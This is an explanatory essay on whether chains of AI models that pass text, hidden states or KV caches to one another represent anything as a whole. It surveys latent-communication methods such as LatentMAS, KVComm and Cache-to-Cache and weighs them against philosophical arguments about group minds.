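# Representational States in AI Pipelines: Whether Chains of Models and Agents Represent Anything as a Whole

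## How components pass their work to one another

Many AI systems are chains in which each model works on what the one before it produced. For example, one language model turns a customer's question into search queries, another goes through the results, and a third drafts the reply. A *pipeline* is a system of two or more models, modules or agents in which the output of one is input to another, and a *component* is any single model, module or agent in it. Researchers have studied for years what the internal states of a single model represent, such as whether some pattern of numbers inside it stands for the fact that a sentence is in French. Whether a chain of models represents anything as a whole, beyond what its parts represent, is a newer and less clear question. Philosophers disagree about what representing requires, but as a first approximation, a state represents something if it carries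 information about that thing and the system uses the information.

A shipping firm might run a small pipeline whose first component, the reader, finds from a parcel's invoice that the parcel contains lithium batteries. The checker holds the rule that parcels with lithium batteries may not fly. The dispatcher writes the instruction "send by road". The instruction is correct because this parcel may not fly. Where, if anywhere, does the system represent that fact?

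Whether any component represents the fact that a parcel may not fly depends on how the components are connected. If the reader sends its finding to the checker, and the checker applies the rule and sends "no air transport" to the dispatcher, the fact is in the checker's state and in its message, and nothing is left to explain. If the reader instead sends the parcel's contents to the dispatcher and the checker sends it the rule, only the dispatcher has both premises, and it may or may not form the conclusion before writing "road". In a third arrangement, the checker is a switch that forwards any record containing the word "lithium" to a dispatcher that writes "send by road" on everything it receives. The reader then has the information about the batteries but not the rule, the switch has the rule but stores nothing about this parcel, and the dispatcher has an instruction to write but no reason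 for it. The pipeline still reliably treats the parcel as one that may not fly.

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The message claim is that "no air transport", which the checker sends to the dispatcher, represents a restriction on this parcel. The component claim is that the checker or the dispatcher has an internal state that represents the restriction. The whole claim is that the pipeline has a *whole-level state*, one that carries information no single component's state carries and that helps to explain what the pipeline does. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for another. Reading the restriction in the message doesn't show whether the dispatcher uses it, and clear evidence that the checker represents the restriction is no reason to think the pipeline has a further state of its own.

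Which of the claims is at issue depends on what passes between components. A *handoff* is the point at which the intermediate output of one component, the *sender*, enters the next, the *receiver*. In a *text handoff*, the message is ordinary written language, while in a *latent handoff* it is a set of internal numerical states that are never converted into words.

### Hidden states, attention and the KV cache

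A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a new vector for every token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent handoffs, uses the term *hidden state* only for the output of a complete layer for one token. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "batteries" reflects little more than the word. Further up, it can also carry the information that the batteries are lithium and are in the parcel on this invoice.

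It picks that up from the other tokens through attention. At each layer the model computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the corresponding values under those weights. As Jin, Kuang and colleagues write it in *Agent Primitives* (2026), with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d as the length of a key:

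Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In "the parcel contains lithium batteries, so it must", the query at "it" may strongly match the key at "parcel", and the value at "parcel" then makes up most of the attention output at "it".

A model writes one token at a time, and in these models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A new token therefore leaves the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged, so the model stores them at every layer in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. Liu distinguishes the prefill phase, in which the model processes a prompt in parallel and fills the cache, from the decode phase, in which it adds one token at a time.

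In an ordinary model of this type, the next step depends only on the cache and the latest token, so an identical model that receives the cache can continue as though it had processed the text itself. Much of the work on latent handoffs relies on this. But *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that newer models such as Qwen3.5 combine ordinary attention with layers that keep a running internal state, so a handoff in these models must include those states too.

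The usual argument for latent handoffs starts by comparing capacities. One token from a vocabulary of V entries conveys at most log₂V bits, which Liu puts at 15 to 17, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers or more has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of hidden states, because a message has many tokens, as Liu says, and capacity is only an upper limit on content. Leaving aside the randomness of sampling, a hidden state that a model computes from an invoice is a function of the invoice and the model's weights, so it cannot contain more information about the parcel than they do. A latent handoff can still pass on the work the model has already done, along with any uncertainty that a written sentence would leave out.

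### From words to hidden states

In a text handoff, the sender decodes its state into tokens and the receiver encodes them again. Liu estimates that this overhead is about twice what it takes to generate the message. But the operator gets a transcript that anyone can read, and the components only need to share a language, so the reader and the checker could come from different companies.

What text tends to lose is the runner-up. If the invoice is smudged and the reader puts 60% on "lithium" and 40% on "alkaline", the message that goes out may simply be "lithium batteries". Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, tried to keep the runner-up with a protocol they named CIPHER. An ordinary model computes a probability pᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and then samples one token. CIPHER skips the sampling and outputs the average of all the token embeddings, weighted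 by those probabilities:

ē = Σᵢ pᵢ · embᵢ

The sender takes this vector as its own next input, and the receiver gets the finished sequence of vectors instead of words. The motivating example is a sum in which LLaMA-2-70B wrote "9" where "6" was correct. The averaged vector still contains some of the 6, which is lost in text. The checker in the parcel pipeline would get a vector somewhere between those for "lithium" and "alkaline".

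Pham and colleagues had models debate answers on five reasoning datasets, and CIPHER beat debate in text by 0.5 to 5.0%. The models must share a tokenizer. A person can still roughly read the message by finding the nearest token to each vector. But the next-word probabilities are the last thing a model computes, and CIPHER passes on none of the intermediate results that produced them.

Components can also pass hidden states, which a model computes before it chooses a token. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that collects the final-layer hidden state at each token as the sender writes a plan. These vectors pass through a small trained adapter and go into the receiver's input between two markers, in place of the plan's words. The receiver is trained to use them.

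Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which an agent has at most 20 steps to reach a goal. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the receiver succeeded on 70.5% of tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 64.3% when the plan came as text. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded on 65.4%, compared with 62.4% with text. A separate model fine-tuned on complete written plans reached 64.9% on the unfamiliar tasks, two fewer successes than Interlat over three runs of 134 tasks. Interlat's advantage over the written-plan model was clearer with a half-billion-parameter model (57.5% against 50.8%). Perhaps more strikingly, after further training of the sender, eight vectors could replace the full sequence with competitive success rates and up to a 24-fold cut in communication time.

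A sender's hidden states also contain a good deal that is no business of the receiver's. The reader's states, for example, reflect its instructions about invoice formats. Tang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, deal with this by sending differences. Their method, State Delta Encoding or SDE, keeps the text message and attaches to each token i the change in hidden state that went with it at a few chosen layers:

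sᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁

When the receiver processes token i of the message, the system adds sᵢ, the difference between neighbouring hidden states of the sender, to the receiver's hidden state at the same layer. The subtraction is meant to remove what the neighbouring states share, much of which is assumed to come from the sender's prompt and role, and to leave the changes that reflect its reasoning. All the agents have to be copies of one model. The transcript stays readable, but the receiver also gets information that isn't in it.

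One of Tang and colleagues' set-ups resembles the parcel case. They split six documents between two agents, which then had up to five rounds of questions and replies to answer a question together. Across all their tasks, SDE beat earlier protocols by up to 17.3%, with the largest gains where the reasoning was complex. The comparison with CIPHER deserves some caution, because they ran CIPHER at a temperature of zero in the split-document tasks. According to Pham and colleagues, the weighted average reduces to the single most probable token at that setting, so CIPHER loses its one distinctive feature and is close to plain text.

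### Handing over the whole cache: LatentMAS

In LatentMAS, the system presented in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the sending agent passes on everything it has stored, and only the last agent writes text. The system requires no training. In its chain form, copies of one model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In its hierarchical form, maths, science and code agents work separately and a summarizer combines their outputs.

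The chain starts with the planner, whose prompt contains the question and a description of its role. The model runs the prompt through its layers to produce a final-layer hidden state for the last token. LatentMAS feeds this state back in as the next input, instead of converting it into word probabilities and picking a word as usual. The experiments used between 0 and 80 of these steps. Zou and colleagues call the resulting vectors latent thoughts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on three tasks rose until somewhere between 40 and 80 steps and then levelled off or fell.

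A vector from the last layer does not look like the embeddings that the first layer normally receives, so LatentMAS needs a way to convert one into the other. Every model has an input matrix E, with one row per token (its embedding), and an output matrix U, also with one row per token, against which it scores that token as the next word. The conversion uses an alignment matrix A that carries each token's row of U to the same token's row of E, as nearly as one matrix can for the whole vocabulary. That is a least-squares problem: choose A to minimise ‖βUA − E‖², where β corrects for a difference in scale. The solution is

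A = (1/β)(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹UᵀE

with a small λ for numerical stability. The system computes A once, and each latent thought h then enters the model as hA.

Zou and colleagues prove that the quantity they minimise limits how far the converted vectors, as a population, can lie from real embeddings. The proof assumes that the same weighted mixtures of tokens underlie both. The conversion raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3% on three benchmarks. Like CIPHER's average, the conversion in LatentMAS turns a model's output back into something like an embedding, but it uses a linear map instead of word probabilities.

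After m steps, the planner's cache holds the keys and values at every layer for all of its prompt tokens and latent thoughts. LatentMAS copies this cache and prepends it to the critic's at each layer, so the critic's keys at layer l become [K_planner; K_critic], and likewise for the values. As the critic processes its prompt, its queries attend to the planner's keys as well as its own. The critic then adds its own latent thoughts and passes the accumulated cache to the refiner. The process repeats until the solver writes an answer.

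One agent can pass its cache to another only if their models match. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering with caches in transit, notes that a shared architecture makes one agent's cache fit the dimensions of the next agent's attention layers. But two models of the same shape with unrelated weights could load each other's caches and still produce nothing sensible from them, so Jin and colleagues restrict their cache handoffs to agents with the same parameters and position encoding.

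Zou and colleagues also offer a theorem on how much latent thoughts could carry. Suppose each hidden state is a combination of d independent features, where d is the length of the vector and each feature is present, absent or present with opposite sign. Then there are 3ᵈ possible states, and expressing m of them in text without loss takes a number of tokens proportional to dm / log V, where V is the vocabulary size. By this measure, a latent step is 236, 377 and 471 times as efficient as a written token for the three Qwen3 models they used. The arithmetic is sound given the assumption, but it counts the vectors that could exist and doesn't show how many of them a model ever produces or how many a receiver could tell apart.

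Measured results are more modest, though the reductions in output tokens and running time are impressive. Zou and colleagues ran nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, commonsense and coding on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two Llama 3 models. They report that average accuracy was 14.6% higher than a single model's when the agents were arranged in a chain, and 13.3% higher when they were arranged in a hierarchy. Compared with the same agents exchanging text, the gains were 2.8% and 4.6%, with 70.8% and 83.7% fewer output tokens, and runs finished 4 and 4.3 times as fast. Part of the reduction in tokens comes from the last agent, which wrote 29.1% fewer on average, perhaps because it no longer had long written reasoning to continue.

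Every comparison with text shows savings, but not every one shows an accuracy gain. In the chain form, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 69.5% to 74.6% on the coding benchmark MBPP+, stayed at 80.5% on HumanEval+, another coding benchmark, and fell 0.3 points on easy science questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell 1.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A gain of 3.4 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, amounts to one problem out of thirty. The unweighted average of the 24 differences that the paper lists for Qwen3 models in the chain form is about 1.5 percentage points, well below the headline 2.8%.

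LatentMAS also changes two things at once, since its agents both reason and communicate without words. To separate the effects, Zou and colleagues tested two hybrids with the 8-billion-parameter model. They compared the hybrids only with full LatentMAS, but the hybrids should also be compared with the ordinary text pipeline, whose scores on the same benchmarks are in their main results.

| Reasoning | Handoff | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
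|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Text | Cache | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Latent | Text (last 128 tokens only) | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| Latent | Cache (full LatentMAS) | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning and the cache handoff both contribute. But compared with the top row, switching only the handoff from text to cache lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, so these figures don't show that the cache handoff by itself produces the full system's gains. The hybrid with latent reasoning and a text handoff was at a disadvantage, because each agent passed on only its last 128 tokens.

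### What the preservation theorem covers

Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless, and they prove that an agent given its predecessor's cache produces outputs equivalent to those it would produce if the predecessor's outputs went directly into its input. The proof proceeds layer by layer. The first layer's inputs are the same either way, so its keys and values are the same, and therefore so are the attention result and the layer's output. That output is the input to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and at each layer above. The proof depends on the cache having come from the same model on the same inputs, because reading the stored keys and values then has the same effect as computing them again.

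Placing the sender's cache first matters more here than the proof makes clear. Because no token attends to later ones, the keys that the planner computed without seeing the critic's prompt are exactly the keys the critic would have computed if the planner's material had come first in its own context. Jin and colleagues instead put the receiver's system prompt first, append the sender's cache, and shift the position codes so that the numbering continues. A receiver that read the same material after its own prompt would have computed somewhat different keys, so the equivalence in their case can only be approximate, as they acknowledge.

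The paper's own data suggest that either the approximation or the comparison is loose. On 351 questions about long documents, Qwen3-8B answered 61.3% correctly with a cache handoff and 51.6% with a text handoff. The two figures should have been close if conditioning on the cache were nearly the same as conditioning on the text and both handoffs delivered the same material.

The theorem is correct about delivery and rather unsurprising, since it restates why models keep caches. It does not show that the receiver uses what it receives. A solver whose attention puts no weight on any inherited position would still satisfy the theorem, because the cache would not affect its output, whether received ready-made or recomputed.

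The case is plausible given how LatentMAS works. Every agent in the chain gets the original question in its own prompt, and the solver's prompt adds that the latent information may be irrelevant and should be ignored if it does not help. Better benchmark scores would not show that the solver uses what the cache represents. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) argues that the same improvement could come from having any well-formed cache in place, even one from a different example. The theorem shows that whatever the sender's cache represents reaches the receiver intact, so it bears on the message claim but not on the component claim about the receiver.

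### Selected layers, and caches from a different model

The reader selects details from the invoice when it writes a sentence to the checker. If it passes its whole cache instead, the message is large and includes the invoice number, the addressee and the price, leaving the checker's attention to select among them.

That can be an advantage when the sender does not know what the receiver will need, as in *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), where the sender reads a document and the receiver sees only a question about it. The two models are copies of one model or fine-tuned versions of a common base, and the sender passes on the keys and values from only some of its layers. To choose these layers, KVComm scores each one by how much attention its heads give to the document's tokens, and combines this score with a bell curve centred at a chosen depth. The curve is based on the hypothesis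 that intermediate layers hold the most transferable content. A single example was enough to choose the layers for a whole test set.

With two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the receiver scored 0.23 on HotpotQA (questions whose answers combine several passages) when it got no message and 0.43 after an exchange in text. It scored 0.46, 0.57 and 0.65 with keys and values from 30%, 50% and 70% of the layers, and 0.73 when it could read the document itself. Except in that last case, the receiver had no access to the document other than through the sender, so a rise of that size is much better evidence that content got across than anything in the LatentMAS results.

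Shi and colleagues also tried an earlier method, by Ramesh and Li, that transfers only the hidden state of the sender's last token and either replaces the receiver's own state with it or blends the two. With the same Llama pair, this method scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on questions about countries, below the 0.05 that the receiver scored with no message. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to damage to the receiver's own state.

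Sending more layers did not always help. With a pair of Falcon models, the score on the country questions fell from 0.46 to 0.40 to 0.19 as the share of layers sent rose from 30% to 70%. With a Qwen pair, sending 30% of the layers gave a score of 0.02 on HotpotQA, lower than sending nothing. The amount sent is evidently a poor guide to how much the receiver benefits. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a later system that sends even less, the cache of only one layer.

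All these cache handoffs assume models with a common ancestor. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, drop that assumption by training a translator. Both models read the same input and build their own caches. For each layer of the receiver, a small network that they call a fuser takes the receiver's cache together with the cache of a corresponding layer in the sender, projects the two into the receiver's format, reweights the result for each attention head, and adds it to what the receiver already had:

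fused cache at layer n = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

Here Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer m, and Fₙ is the fuser. A learned gate determines whether anything is added at each layer. The system pairs the two models' layers from last to first. Where their tokenizers split the text differently, it pairs each receiver token with the sender token that covers most of it. Fu and colleagues keep both language models frozen and train only the fusers, using half a million general examples.

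A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 receiver, tested with three senders, gained about 10 to 12 points of accuracy on average across four multiple-choice benchmarks. Its accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with a text handoff, and it ran 2.5 times as fast on average. On one benchmark, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write its message, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

Little of this improvement depends on the sender being a different model from the receiver. Alone, the receiver averages about 37% across the four benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the same training data, with no sender, raises the average to 41.5%. Adding a fuser and a second copy of the receiver as sender raises it to 46.4%, and replacing that copy with a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raises it to 48.0%. Fu and colleagues take the last step as a sign that the two models understand the input in complementary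 ways, which may be right, but that step accounts for only about 1.6 of the roughly eleven points gained.

The fuser in that experiment has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as either of the models it connects, so it is hard to regard it as only a channel between them. If the reader and the checker exchanged caches through a fuser like this, the parcel pipeline would have a fourth component, and the conclusion that this parcel may not fly could first form in the fuser rather than in either model.

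## Philosophical arguments about what a whole can represent

A fuser that adjusts one model's cache based on another's carries information about the parcel and affects what happens to it. A switch that forwards records containing the word "lithium" also does both, but few people would say the switch represents a shipping restriction. Most philosophers who write about representation therefore require more than information and a causal effect.

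In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) gather five conditions for representation from the main theories: a representation carries information about the world, causes behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it stands for, and exists because of some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. Some philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong.

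*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a shorter list of conditions that is easier to apply to a pipeline. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if R carries information about z, S can exploit that information, exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. The system can be any organised physical entity, such as a fish, a computer or a neural network, so the account does not rule out pipelines.

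This makes it quite easy for a pipeline to represent things. The checker's hidden states are also internal states of the pipeline. If one of them encodes the restriction on this parcel, and the final instruction depends on it in the right way, then the pipeline represents the restriction because the checker does. The message "no air transport" is also an internal state of the pipeline, although it lies outside both components it connects. But in these cases the pipeline only inherits what a part or a message already represents, which is not enough for a whole-level state.

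### Applying the conditions to the parcel

Yetman measures information by how much a state reduces uncertainty:

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

H(z), the entropy of z, is the average surprise at finding out whether z holds, and H(z|R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows R. Suppose that one parcel in ten contains lithium batteries and is therefore barred from air transport. H(z) is then about 0.47 bits, and a "no air transport" message that appears on exactly those parcels carries all 0.47. The reader's finding that the batteries are lithium carries just as much, even though the reader was never given the rule, because the parcels with lithium batteries are exactly the ones that are barred. With the switch in place of the checker, the mere arrival of a record at the dispatcher also carries the full 0.47 bits.

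So as long as the rule stays fixed, we cannot tell a state about batteries from a state about restrictions by the information it carries. If the rule varied by destination, the reader's finding about the batteries would no longer show whether a parcel may fly, but the conclusion of a checker that knew the destination still would.

The causal condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Jerry Fodor, excludes information that makes no difference to what the system does. They illustrate it with Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a network's hidden states) recovered the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. That alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board, since a powerful enough probe could compute the board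 from a list of moves stored in the hidden states. Li and colleagues therefore edited the internal states the probes had identified, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

Yetman adds that the effect must depend on the content. A person who navigates by a map of Toronto uses its information about the streets, but a person who soaks up spilled milk with it does not. Some latent messages may be closer to the second case. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a cache can improve a receiver's answers merely because some well-formed cache is in place. In that case, the message's content does not contribute to the improvement. Similarly, a dispatcher that writes "send by road" on everything it receives makes no use of the words "no air transport", however accurate they are.

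The versions of the parcel pipeline also differ in robustness. Behaviour is robust, in Yetman's sense, if small changes in the surroundings do not disrupt it. Othello-GPT still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, which would be very surprising if it had only memorised sequences. The pipeline with the switch is less robust. When an invoice lists "Li-ion cells", the word "lithium" never appears in the record, so the switch does nothing and the parcel goes by air. A language model in the checker's place would probably catch the mistake.

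Philosophers disagree more about whether a representation must be able to be wrong. Harding's three criteria for language models, which Yetman discusses, require that a state carry information about a property, that the system use the information for a task, and that the state could in principle misrepresent the property. Her reasoning resembles that of Nicholas Shea, who holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and incorrect representation explains why it fails. Yetman rejects the third criterion, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably fail, and a driver who keeps to the highways will succeed with a map that gets everything else wrong.

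Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that a map could represent streets without being capable of error about them. Requiring that a state be capable of error is useful for pipelines because it forces a decision about what the state is supposed to track. Suppose a parcel contains lithium grease, a lubricant that is allowed on aircraft. If the checker writes "no air transport", its message is false, because the meanings of English words don't depend on what the pipeline does with them. If instead the switch forwards the record and the parcel goes by road, it is unclear whether the pipeline misrepresented the parcel as restricted or the switch correctly detected the word "lithium".

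In teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on the function that explains why the state exists. On these theories, a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a model's states functions in much the same way, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They hold that it does not matter that training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

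In a pipeline, this selection can happen at several levels. Even if the components' training had nothing to do with parcels, the firm may have tried several ways of connecting them and chosen this one because it kept batteries off planes. In that case, keeping batteries off planes is the function of the wiring, and the grease is an error. The same question arises for latent messages. Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS uses models without further training. Their original training shaped the planner's cache to help the same model continue its own text, so informing a critic is a new use for it. Du and colleagues trained their receiver to use the vectors it gets, so those vectors have a better claim to have been selected as messages.

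Language models do rather well on the structural condition, while simple wholes do badly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it about another part. According to Yetman, the correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, and 36% after the experimenters rotated the whole colour space, which changed the individual pairs but preserved the relations between colours. When the pairs were randomly shuffled, the figure was 13%. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a structural match does not fix what a state refers to, since several sets of things can share a structure. A pipeline whose only relevant states are "air" and "road" has hardly any structure that could mirror anything.

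Much the same holds for reasoning. A dispatcher that receives both the contents and the rule can combine them as a person would, and can answer related questions, such as whether the parcel may travel on a seaplane. The version with the switch goes from "lithium" to "road" without drawing the conclusion that connects them, and it cannot answer the seaplane question. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that such conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They also report that Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, so the contrast between a model and a box of switches is less sharp than it first appears.

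### The case for group-level states

The idea that a cognitive system can be larger than a person is much older than language models. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, spent time on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s and came to treat the navigation team as a single computational system. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes computation as the passing of representational states from one medium to another, which can happen inside a head or between people, instruments and charts. To fix a ship's position near a coast, observers take bearings on landmarks and a plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship's position is where the lines cross, so no single bearing is enough to determine it.

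Hutchins concludes that groups, depending on how they are organised, have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. He also simulated communities of communicating neural networks and found that more communication is not always better. Shi and colleagues similarly found that scores sometimes fell when they sent receivers more layers of a cache.

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) examines how the crew of an MD-80 airliner keeps track of the minimum safe speeds during a landing, which depend on the plane's weight and the position of its flaps and slats. One pilot reads the weight from a display, turns to the card for that weight in a booklet, and puts it where both pilots can see it. They then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the corresponding speeds on their airspeed dials. The card for 122,000 pounds lists 227 knots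 with flaps and slats retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

Hutchins calls the booklet a long-term memory of the cockpit. He regards opening it at the right page as a computation, because choosing the page for a given weight also selects the speeds. Studying the cockpit rather than the pilot has the advantage that many of the cockpit's representations can be observed directly, as can many of those in a text pipeline.

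The cockpit example most clearly supports the message claim, because the card represents the speeds outside anyone's head. But the card holds all of the speeds by itself, so it is not an example of information that only the whole has. The ship example comes closer, at least for the few seconds between the sightings and the plotting. During that time, the position follows from several bearings that no one has yet combined, but once they are plotted, the chart holds the position by itself.

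Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), objects to inferring group-level cognition from distributed cognition. Many agents can contribute knowledge and skill to solving a problem without the group being a further agent that solves it. Group-level cognition would require the group to have states whose intentionality, or aboutness, is original rather than borrowed from someone's interpretation. By that standard, readable messages between the reader and the checker are little evidence that the pipeline has such states, since the messages get their meaning from English.

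The philosopher Bryce Huebner argues that some groups can have minds. Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, argues that philosophers are wrong to assume that only individuals have mental states. According to a review of his later book *Macrocognition*, the book assumes that we may posit representational states only where they explain something that nothing else already explains. Huebner does not count the scientists who worked under J. Robert Oppenheimer as a group mind, for example, because their collective behaviour came from an organisation that existed to carry out Oppenheimer's goals.

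Many AI pipelines would fail that test. If an engineer designed every handoff to keep batteries off planes, the engineer's intention explains why lithium parcels go by road, and there is little reason to attribute an attitude to the pipeline itself. There would be more reason to do so if the components had developed their own messages in training and the engineer could not say what those messages mean.

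### Three checkers and a conjunction

According to Rupert's *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent in their book *Group Agency* (2011) as something that has representational states, motivational states and the ability to combine them so as to act on its environment. List argues that some groups qualify. His argument is that the best social-scientific theories of how firms behave in markets attribute beliefs and desires to the firms themselves, and that we should take the commitments of our best theories at face value unless we have a reason not to. He concludes that we should provisionally accept that there are group agents.

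A voting problem explains why such beliefs could differ from the members' own. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges and called it the *doctrinal paradox*. Suppose the aviation rule is narrower than before and bars a parcel from flying if its batteries are lithium (p) and exceed a size limit (q). Three checking agents vote on p, on q and on "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
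|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts that the batteries are lithium, accepts that they are too large, and rejects the claim that they are both. If the agents decided each of the first two claims by an independent coin toss and then voted consistently on the conjunction, the majority would be inconsistent in this way in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. Separate tests are needed to measure how incoherent real pipelines of language models are.

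List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For an agenda like this one, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must work for every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, and decide each proposition in the same way, by the votes on that proposition alone.

One solution is for the group to vote only on p and q and infer the rest. In the example, the group then accepts "p and q" although two of its three members reject it. If agent A still accepted everything but B and C rejected both p and q, the members would still be split one to two against "p and q", but the group would now reject it. So under this procedure, the members' views on whether the parcel may fly do not determine the group's view.

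The three agents' views on p and q, together with the voting procedure, do determine the firm's verdict on the conjunction. The procedure is a substantial addition to those views, because the same agents would produce the opposite verdict if the firm took a direct vote on the conjunction. This fits the argument in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states* (Epstein, 2022) that, except in rare, simple cases, a group's attitudes cannot be adequately analyzed in terms of its members' attitudes alone.

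The paradox is good evidence that a group's verdict can differ from what its members think. It is weaker evidence that the whole has a state of its own, because something has to count the votes. If the firm adds a fourth component that tallies the votes on p and q and draws the conclusion, that component's state carries the verdict, so there is no need to posit a further state of the whole.

### Rupert's argument from explanation

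Robert Rupert makes roughly this argument against group minds in general. In *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014), he holds that if groups have mental states, those states must play a causal and explanatory role. He considers only cognitive states, the ones that contribute to intelligent behaviour, because he thinks he would win too easily if groups also had to be conscious.

His main example is a company. People say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and the intention seems to explain why Sally has a job offer, a key to an office and money from Microsoft in her account. But members of the hiring committee voted for her, someone sent the letter, and others arranged the payments. Their beliefs, decisions and messages explain everything that happened to Sally, and a further intention on the part of Microsoft would be gratuitous. Rupert puts the general argument as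 follows:

1. If nobody can establish that group cognitive states do distinctive explanatory work, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they do not exist.
2. Nobody can establish this at present, and there is no independent reason.
3. So we should tentatively conclude that group cognitive states do not exist.

The argument works well when the checker applies the rule, because the checker's state, its message and the dispatcher's response completely explain the instruction. The argument works equally well when the dispatcher gets both premises and draws the conclusion. The explanation is also complete in the version with the switch, which looks more promising for a defender of group states because no component ever concludes that the parcel may not fly. Rupert lets the explanation include physical structures that are not themselves cognitive,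 and the switch is one of these.

Information theory gives Rupert some further support. Everything about the parcel that influences the instruction passes through the dispatcher, so the dispatcher's state, including its input, carries at least as much information about the restriction as the instruction does. The same is true of the last component in any chain that ends in a single component. A whole-level state, if there is one, must therefore exist either earlier in the run, while one component has the contents and another has the rule, or in a pipeline that acts through several components at once.

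The cognitive scientists Goldstone and Gureckis objected that this style of argument would also eliminate individual minds. Neurons presumably explain everything a person does, so by the same reasoning people have no beliefs. Rupert replies that people have first-person evidence of their own mental states, and that everyday psychology's success in predicting behaviour is further evidence. His more important reply is that the two eliminations differ in kind. Replacing beliefs with neurons would abandon psychology for another science, and psychology describes patterns that neuroscience can express only as a hodgepodge. Replacing Microsoft's intention with its employees' intentions stays within psychology and only removes a duplicate.

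These replies do not apply quite as well to AI. We have no first-person evidence about the states of language models, so we have to justify attributing states to a component by what they explain, just as we do for the pipeline. The point about duplicates applies to a pipeline of language models that already represent parcels and rules. But if the firm built the same system out of ten thousand relays, none of which represented anything, a state of the whole would not duplicate any representation in the parts. Rupert's argument would then have no more force against the whole than it has against a brain made of neurons.

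Huebner's subtler version of the objection is that parts of a person's cognitive system also carry some of the same contents as the person's beliefs. Rupert accepts the consequence, holding that a person's cognition is just the activity of these mechanisms, with no personal level above them. Someone who takes the same view of pipelines can still say that the pipeline represents the restriction, but only in the sense that it has a checker that represents it.

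A pattern that seems to exist only at the level of the group can come from adding up what its members do individually. Rupert's example is foraging animals, which spread themselves over feeding sites in proportion to the food. If 80% of the food is at one site, about 80% of the animals go there, as if the population had solved a problem. But a single great tit already divides its visits this way, so a hundred of them produce the pattern by simple aggregation.

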